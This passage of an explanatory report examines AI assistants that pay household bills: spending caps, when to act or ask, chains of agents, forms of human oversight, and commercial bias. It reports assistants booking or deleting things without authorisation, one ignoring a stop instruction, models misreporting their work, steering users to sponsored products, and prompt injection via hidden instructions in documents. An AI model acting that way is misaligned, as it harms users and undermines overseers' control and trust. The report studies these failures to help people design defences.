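| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, most of the gain comes from delegating at all, and the cap removes only about 13 per cent of the remaining loss. The cap matters much more when the bias is 0.3. An uncapped assistant with that much bias does worse than a fixed budget, but a capped one does clearly better. When the bias is 0.5, delegation gains nothing. The assistant would always choose to spend at least 0.5, which is also the cap, so it spends exactly that amount whatever the value of *r*.

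The model assumes that the householder knows *b*, which no provider publishes and which may vary from one purchase to the next. It also assumes that the assistant never makes an honest mistake or meets a fraudster, and that there is only one purchase, so the assistant can't split a large one into several small ones. It considers the amount spent but not what is bought. The householder can't check the result, ask to approve expensive purchases or change provider, though any of these might work better than a cap.

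The bias can also be in the opposite direction. An assistant that takes "keep the bills low" too literally might choose home insurance that pays out almost nothing. The same calculation then gives a minimum of *b* instead of a maximum.

### When to act and when to ask

A spending cap treats every £40 purchase alike, including one the householder clearly asked for and one the assistant has only inferred. Armesto and Kolb's "delegation envelope" takes this difference into account. The envelope is the set of actions that an assistant may take without asking. An action belongs in it if the assistant is confident enough that all four groups of terms permit it: the action is what the person asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and falls within the assistant's authority. In short, the assistant acts alone if:

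*probability that the action is authorised ≥ threshold for an action this serious*

The confidence threshold for acting without asking never falls as the stakes rise. In an invented example, the threshold is 80 per cent for drafting an email, 95 per cent for a £50 purchase and 99 per cent for a £500 contract. An assistant that is 96 per cent confident in each case writes the draft and makes the purchase, but asks before signing the contract.

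Armesto and Kolb don't specify how fast the threshold should rise, but one way to set it is to compare the expected costs of acting and asking. Let *p* be the probability that the action is authorised, *H* the harm if it isn't, and *k* the cost of interrupting the householder to ask. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*, so it is better than asking when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*H*. If the inconvenience of an interruption is valued at £2.50 and an unauthorised purchase would waste £50, the threshold is 0.95. It rises to 0.99 if getting out of an unwanted contract would cost £250.

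Even 96 per cent is hard to reach, because if errors on the four conditions are independent, an assistant that is 99 per cent sure of each is only about 96 per cent sure that all four hold.

The rule also depends on the assistant's confidence being accurate. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that AI models tend to be overconfident, including when they are wrong. If only 90 per cent of the actions that an assistant rates at 96 per cent are authorised, one in ten of its £50 purchases at that rating will be unauthorised, and the 0.95 threshold will not stop any of them. An assistant's confidence can also depend on irrelevant details of wording. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring how much the envelope changes when someone rephrases the mandate without altering its meaning. For example, "keep our bills down" and "keep our bills low" should permit the same purchases.

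An assistant can avoid every unauthorised action by asking about everything, but it then saves the householder very little work. Armesto and Kolb therefore count needless questions as failures too, and would report their rate alongside that of unauthorised actions. Their paper presents a framework and proposed tests but contains no experiments. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, a company that builds systems of this kind. The basic rule is sensible, but nobody yet knows how well assistants can apply it in ordinary homes.

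### Passing work to other agents

Assistants increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents. The household's assistant might ask a comparison agent to search the market and a switching agent to complete the paperwork. The switching agent may take its instructions from the comparison agent, but Ferreira points out that whoever assigns a subtask is not necessarily the principal. The principal is still the householder, who may not know that either agent exists.

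Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent delegating a subtask should pass on only the authority the subtask requires, never all of its own. This practice is known as privilege attenuation. The comparison agent needs the household's postcode and annual consumption, but not access to the inbox. The switching agent needs authority to sign up for one named tariff, but not access to the payment card.

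Authority should never grow as it passes from one agent to the next, mainly because the householder can't inspect the chain. They know only what they granted to the first agent. That grant is an upper limit on everything that happens further along only if no agent can add authority of its own. Otherwise, an assistant with a £50 cap could get round it by asking an agent with a £5,000 cap to make the purchase.

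That agent may have properly acquired its £5,000 cap from someone else. This leads to what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with legitimate credentials into misusing them. The switching agent may work for thousands of households and be able to change any of their contracts. If it checks only whether it can make a change, a forged message from one customer could switch a neighbour's supplier. It also needs to check that the household whose contract would change has authorised it.

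Spending limits need extra care because the spending of separate agents adds up. An assistant with £50 left to spend could authorise two agents to spend up to £50 each. Neither agent has more authority than the assistant, but together they can spend £100. The assistant has to divide the budget between them or make both draw on the same £50.

Tomašev and colleagues also separate the right to do a task from the right to pass it on. An agent may be good at choosing tariffs but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy. In that case, it should have an independent checker confirm the transfer of permissions.

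The purpose of a task can get lost between agents even when none of them gains extra authority. The householder mentions that everyone is at home during the day, but the assistant asks the comparison agent only for "the cheapest tariff for this consumption", and the switching agent receives only a tariff code. Every agent stays within its permissions, yet the household pays high daytime prices. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions an agent carries out without question. When this zone is wide, a small misunderstanding can pass through a long chain of agents uncorrected.

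The delegation envelope gives a rough way to handle this. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each handover has a 0.97 probability of preserving the householder's meaning. The probability that two handovers preserve it is then about 0.94. That is below the 0.95 needed for a £50 purchase, so the last agent should ask before buying anything at that price. Tomašev and colleagues propose that long chains include points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further along or stop and get new authority from the person.

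Withdrawing authority also has to work along the chain. If a monitoring system flags an agent as suspicious, Tomašev and colleagues want every permission derived from that agent's permissions to stop working immediately. This is easier when each permission refers back to the one it came from. However, withdrawing permissions does not take back a password or a copy of the data that an agent has already received.

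### Assistants that exceed their mandate

Assistants also do things nobody authorised even when the request was clear. Vogel recounts two press reports from the summer of 2026 about an assistant called Instinct. An investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, said it had sent an innocuous email for her without checking first. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Yeh had delegated only the search, not the choice or the booking. Separate permissions for searching and booking would have helped in his case, but a $250 spending cap would not have.

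Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, but there is better evidence that it worries developers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. An update, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

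OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was willing to go beyond a request without asking for further directions. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor in the evaluations of both scope and reporting.

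These reports don't give the rates at which the model exceeded its instructions, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. OpenAI also found it in testing before release. Still, the newer model was worse at staying within its instructions than the model it was meant to replace. A householder who sets permissions in September and doesn't change them may face a different risk in October if the provider has changed the model. Limits that the bank and the energy supplier enforce don't depend on which model the provider is using.

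The two faults are also worse together. If an assistant exceeds its authority but accurately reports what it did, the householder may be able to cancel the action, whereas a false report leaves them to find out some other way. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents since July 2025, kept by the security firm Manifold, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. A monthly bank statement would show an unexpected payment sooner, if the householder still reads it.

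## What a person's approval controls

Instructions can't cover every question in advance, so someone who has an AI assistant pay their household bills usually keeps some way of checking on it. They can approve each action beforehand, approve a plan and let the assistant carry it out, watch the work and interrupt, or review the results afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What the householder sees | What they can still change | How it fails |
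|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed step, such as "Send this file to the comparison site?" | That step, before it happens | Requests come too often to read, or don't show what the step leads to |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before any of them happen | The whole approach | The assistant departs from the plan, or meets a choice the plan didn't mention |
| Watching and interrupting | The work as it happens | Whatever the assistant hasn't done yet | The householder looks away or reacts too late |
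| Reviewing afterwards | The result, and usually the assistant's own account of it | Only what someone can still reverse | Mistakes look plausible, or the account omits them |

People mix these forms. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits beforehand, planned jobs with the agent and reviewed the finished work, but they rarely watched the agent work.

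### Approving each action

Requiring a householder's approval for each action guarantees them only formal authority, meaning that nothing happens without their consent. They have real authority only if they can tell a good request from a bad one, and a request may not contain enough information for that.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Similarly, a householder might approve sending a "usage summary" to a comparison site without knowing that the assistant had copied bank details into it.

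Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, with 20 for each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
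| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated than with the log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

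At these rates, an approval is limited evidence that a request is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of all requests are unsafe. Of the requests people approve, about 3.1 per cent would still be unsafe with a short description, and about 1.5 per cent with the consequence stated.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the household example. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of these seven actions. Of these people, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport, 35 per cent let it read recent bank transactions, and 21 per cent let it announce publicly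 that the user was travelling. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan's data don't show why they approved so many. People reported a strong sense of control under every design, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection someone has.

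The day was scripted, and nobody's own money or data was at risk. Approving an unrequested action also isn't always a mistake, since some people may have welcomed the call to the airport. That explanation is less convincing when the action was reading their bank transactions.

These results also affect when an assistant should ask. The earlier rule compared the cost of an interruption, *k*, with the harm from an unauthorised action, *H*, and assumed that the householder would always answer correctly. If the householder catches only a share *d* of unauthorised actions, the assistant should act without asking when its confidence is above 1 − *k*/(*d* × *H*). With a £2.50 interruption and £50 at stake, the threshold was 0.95. If *d* is 0.6, roughly the share that people blocked when every action needed their approval, the threshold falls to about 0.92. It falls because asking prevents less harm,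 although the purchase is no safer than before.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to requests because they receive so many. Anthropic's Claude Code asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these requests.

That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would accept 95 per cent of requests if 95 per cent were harmless. Reports of accidents are better evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), named after the "YOLO mode" in which an agent never asks permission, examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some cases involved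 both. But in a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1 per cent of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permission requests.

Previously, users who tired of Claude Code's requests for approval could either confine the agent to an isolated environment, which takes work to maintain, or switch off the requests and let it do anything. Anthropic's automatic mode replaces most of these requests with checks by a second AI model, which blocks potentially damaging actions that it classifies as unauthorised by the user.

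Anthropic found that this model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. A household assistant would make the same mistake if it took "sort out the broadband" as consent to a two-year contract.

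Anthropic considers the mode much better for people who had switched off approval requests, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with the mode when the stakes are high. But few people may review that carefully. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model selected which actions needed a person's approval. It correctly sent all seven unrequested actions for approval, and people approved 46 per cent of them.

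### Approving a plan

Approving a plan lets the householder make one considered decision instead of several hurried ones. The plan might be to read last year's bills, compare fixed tariffs, choose the cheapest without an exit fee and switch. The planning stage is also the best time to correct a misunderstanding, because the assistant hasn't done anything yet.

However, people tend to assume that the assistant will do what the plan describes. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged the finished work partly by the quality of the plan, though agents sometimes forgot earlier decisions or strayed from the task. A plan also can't list choices nobody has foreseen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people used an agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual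 aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

Checks at intermediate points can catch such problems before the assistant builds on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and fix their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time when people checked at points chosen by a mathematical model than when they checked only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

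A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why a few checks can be faster than one or many. Suppose that switching supplier takes 12 one-minute steps, each with a 3 per cent chance of error. A check takes half a minute, and if it finds an error, the assistant repeats everything since the last successful check. The expected time is 18.0 minutes with one check at the end, 15.2 minutes with a check after every fourth step, and 18.6 minutes with a check after every step.

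The calculation assumes that every check finds every error and that the assistant can repeat any step. If the eighth step is an irreversible payment, the householder needs to check the work before that step, even if the next calculated checkpoint comes later.

### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. It used records of Claude Code sessions to show how people's habits changed with experience. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that thousands of business customers had built on Anthropic's models.

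New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

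Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops and asked for approval in 11 per cent. The study doesn't establish whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users now step in when something needs correcting instead of approving every step, which doesn't necessarily mean they have given up supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the data as oversight changing form. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

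Experienced users' higher interruption rate may not mean that they supervise Claude more closely. They still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Across all users, only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or supply missing context in about 3 per cent of turns. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step when Claude asks, so some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

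Some of the supervision that people drop as they gain experience may have been unnecessary. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The data show that supervision changes with experience, but to show that it becomes better targeted, Anthropic would have to compare how many serious mistakes new and experienced users miss.

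In the sample of tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The rate of human involvement was 67 per cent for complex work and 87 per cent for the simplest work. Claude assigned these labels. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73 per cent is an upper limit.

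The irreversible share is also easy to misread, because it is measured per action rather than per job. If a job took 50 actions and each independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about a third of jobs would include at least one. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change before releasing it. A household assistant that sends emails and makes payments may well take irreversible actions more often.

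Some evidence suggests that supervising an agent helps with everyday tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web design in 14 of 16 tasks. But they found it mentally tiring to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and they became less aware of the manipulation.

An interruption also has to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and didn't stop when she told it to.

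### Reviewing afterwards

Reviewing finished work lets the householder do something else in the meantime, but they have to find mistakes in work they didn't do. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. An agent wrote code for them, and in some tasks it left a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew those checks covered only basic functions.

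They fixed 28 per cent of these hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51 per cent in the second. In 79 per cent of failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of 71 tasks, people did something beyond the required check, but often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Only about half the tasks included a test that could expose the defect. A householder makes the same kind of mistake by checking that the new monthly payment is lower without looking for an exit fee. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

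An obvious failure made people more careful, but the effect may not have lasted. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a failure the system had pointed out, and only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent's answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the original display. A study of 12 people can't measure these effects precisely, but the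 increase in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

### When the assistant's report is wrong

Even a careful reviewer can miss a mistake if the assistant's report leaves it out. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person asked an agent to order pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the person believed it, although the basket contained only two.

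Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that agents' descriptions of their work didn't always match what they did. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, and sounded confident even then. A household assistant might likewise report that it had compared the market without mentioning that two suppliers' websites wouldn't load. The householder would see a sensible recommendation and have no reason to look further.

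Researchers are trying to automate part of the search for omissions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring systems can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, and the evidence for them. For now, the householder can compare the assistant's report with records it didn't write, such as the supplier's confirmation and the bank statement.

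### Matching the form to the decision

The choice of oversight depends mainly on whether someone can easily undo the action and when the householder can best spot a mistake.

Individual approval suits rare actions that are costly or irreversible and whose important facts fit in a short request. Paying someone new and signing a two-year contract are good examples. The request should state the total cost, the exit terms and what personal information the assistant will share. The assistant must also ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the person and gives them no control over it.

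Approving a plan suits a longer job that depends on preferences, such as switching energy supplier. The householder can decide in advance whether they want a fixed price, and tell the assistant to stop if it can't find a figure it needs. Few people will keep watching routine work, but watching is worthwhile for a short, unfamiliar job, such as the assistant's first use of a supplier's website, provided the householder can stop the assistant.

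Reviewing afterwards is enough for frequent, low-stakes actions that are easy to undo, such as filing bills or drafting emails. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) accepts logging and later checks for low-risk steps, but recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. It also says agents should prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message, which gives the householder more time to find a mistake. When reviewing afterwards, checking a few actions thoroughly is probably better than glancing at all of them, because a quick look misses so much.

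None of these forms works well when the householder can't recognise the mistake even with the relevant facts on the screen. They might miss a convincing forged bill in an approval request, a plan and a later review, so they still need the spending limit at the bank.

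## Whose interests the assistant serves

A householder can approve the wrong tariff even when it costs less than the old one, stays within every limit and matches the assistant's description. The supplier may have paid for the recommendation, or the assistant may have accepted the first offer it received, and in either case the householder sees only a saving.

How much this matters depends on what the householder would have done without an assistant, and in many homes the answer is nothing.

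### The case for delegating

Understanding tariffs, switching supplier and pursuing complaints take time and concentration. *Agentic AI and consumers* points out that this falls hardest on households with little time, confidence or capacity to spare. An assistant can check the market continuously, flag unused subscriptions and act before a price rises. It may also be able to deal with the small print. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences*, Pasquale envisages consumers describing the data collection they want to avoid, and automated agents finding and declining the terms that allow it. Assistants could also give people who dread phoning a supplier the same persistence as people who enjoy haggling.

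Even a biased assistant can help people who would not switch tariffs on their own. Suppose, using invented figures, that a household pays £200 a year more on its old tariff than it would on the best one. Its assistant favours suppliers that pay commission, and chooses a tariff that costs £60 a year more than the best one. The household is £140 a year better off if it would never have switched otherwise, but £60 a year worse off if it would have found the best tariff itself.

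Some experimental evidence supports the consumer case. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which assistants shopped for up to 100 customers among 300 businesses, whose own agents answered questions and made offers. Each assistant had to meet all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. When the researchers gave the assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

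But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how long the list was. So an assistant that can read 60 tariffs in seconds may still not compare them all properly.

### Misread preferences and poor comparisons

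An assistant can serve its user badly even when it has no conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's staff, after interviewing each of them for less than ten minutes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. That mistake was obvious, but users are much less likely to notice a poor choice between similar products.

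*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which AI models shopped in a mock online store that showed eight products on a page. In one test, the products were identical except that one cost 1 per cent less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose a more expensive one over 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so over 25 per cent of the time.

The researchers also shuffled positions, prices, ratings and labels at random. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 strongly favored products in the left-hand column. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list of data instead of a page.

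Bansal and colleagues found an even stronger bias towards whoever replied first. The models they tested chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and rarely chose the third. An energy supplier could therefore win the household's custom by replying first. The householder would see a reasonable tariff and never learn that a better offer arrived a minute later.

### Advertising and commission

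Providers have a strong reason to seek income from someone other than the user. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but just over 50 million subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. The user could take either of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

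The result also holds for some newer models. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time on average. Two Qwen models released in February and April 2026 did so 81 and 73 per cent of the time.

In another test, the assistant was instructed to promote payday lenders, and a user in financial distress asked for help. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and OpenAI's models did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues identified promotion by keywords, so a warning against payday loans would also have counted, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare.

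Most people don't notice this kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it. They measured detection as the share of books a person named as promoted that really were, or zero if the person noticed nothing.

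| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

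It is less clear that the readers lost anything. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, all the groups kept the book at similar rates. Learning about the promotion reduced that rate by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. But a random sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other, whereas a tariff that charges £60 more for the same electricity is worse.

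A provider can also influence a choice before a product is recommended, through the questions its assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, had GPT-6 Sol ask simulated shoppers one question each. A separate recommender, which wasn't told who the sponsor was, then chose between two products. A mild commercial instruction changed none of the 40 choices. When Li told GPT-6 Sol to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product 70 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent.

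The assistant might ask a householder, "Would you rather have a fixed price or a better app?" The householder truthfully answers "a fixed price", and the assistant recommends the sponsor's fixed tariff without mentioning that a rival's has no exit fee. The householder is unlikely to object, because the recommendation matches their answer. In Li's test, an AI judge likewise rated all 20 of the recommendations it checked as consistent with what the shopper had said. Li's shoppers and their preferences were invented, so the test shows that the method can work, but not that any provider uses it.

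### The provider's own services

A provider that also runs a shop can profit from its assistant's recommendations even if no one pays it to make them. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, cite a statement by Walmart's chief executive that customers who used Sparky, its assistant, spent roughly 35 per cent more than those who didn't. People with a lot to buy have more reason to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't prove that it caused the extra spending. But Walmart has little incentive to build an assistant that sends people to a cheaper shop.

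The household's assistant might similarly favour its provider's own payment service or energy partner. The householder could notice the connection if the two share a brand, but wouldn't know which alternatives the assistant had passed over.

A marketplace can influence other companies' assistants too. In the mock store, an "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. A marketplace that gave this label to its own brand would probably sway even assistants that have no connection to the marketplace.

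### Sellers who write for assistants

Sellers can adapt their pages to whatever assistants respond to. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures for a product and its competitors, and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features. They then reran the same 200 shopping trials. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the most successful raised its product's share by 23.6 points.

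Some sellers will cheat. Bansal and colleagues edited businesses' descriptions to include fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden commands. The commands often made GPT-4o and two small open-weight models send every payment to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation.

A householder could spot a fake award by reading the supplier's page, but they used an assistant so that they wouldn't have to. They would be even less likely to notice that a seller had worded an honest description to make one particular model more likely to choose that seller.

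### A stronger assistant on the other side

An energy supplier may have its own agent, which may bargain better than the household's. In Anthropic's trial, each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

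As a seller, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

The participants didn't notice. On a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

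The participants were colleagues trading unwanted belongings in a friendly market, so the price gaps may not carry over to energy contracts. But if better models cost more, households that can't afford them may get worse deals without realising it, even though they stand to gain most from delegating.

### What newer models have fixed

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. The most recent models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost always respected an explicit budget, colour or brand, and GPT-4.1 missed small discounts less often than GPT-4o. In the Magentic Marketplace tests, crude manipulation no longer worked on the best models, though it still worked on small ones.

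The evidence on how position affects assistants' choices is mixed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly preferred certain positions in the mock store, but showed hardly any preference when Bansal and colleagues changed the order of three identical businesses in search results. Every model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, still preferred the first offer. These models are now more than a year old, so the exact rates are out of date. Preferences can also change suddenly, as when one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top.

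Better models won't necessarily solve the problem of sponsorship, because a model that follows instructions well can also follow its provider's commercial ones. GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in these experiments, asked fair questions under Li's mild instruction but asked one-sided ones when told to.

### Surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing means using personal data to set the price a particular person sees. In *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026), the Consumer Federation of America called agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access, with less responsibility.

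An assistant with access to a householder's inbox could work out when their current tariff ends, what they earn and whether they ignored the last three price rises. It needs some of this information to find a good deal. A supplier with the same information could offer the smallest discount that would stop the householder leaving. The householder would see only their own price, so they couldn't tell that a neighbour had a better one.

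None of the experiments above tested whether sellers raise prices using data from assistants. But Wu and colleagues found that models already treat people differently according to their apparent wealth. The models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off users 64 per cent of the time and to poorer users 49 per cent of the time, although nobody had told them to treat the two groups differently.

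An assistant could also protect its user, for example by asking for quotes without revealing who wants them, or by behaving like a customer who is about to leave. So the Federation's warning applies most strongly when the provider sells goods, takes payments from sellers or shares data with them, and less strongly when only the user pays for the assistant and it keeps their data private.

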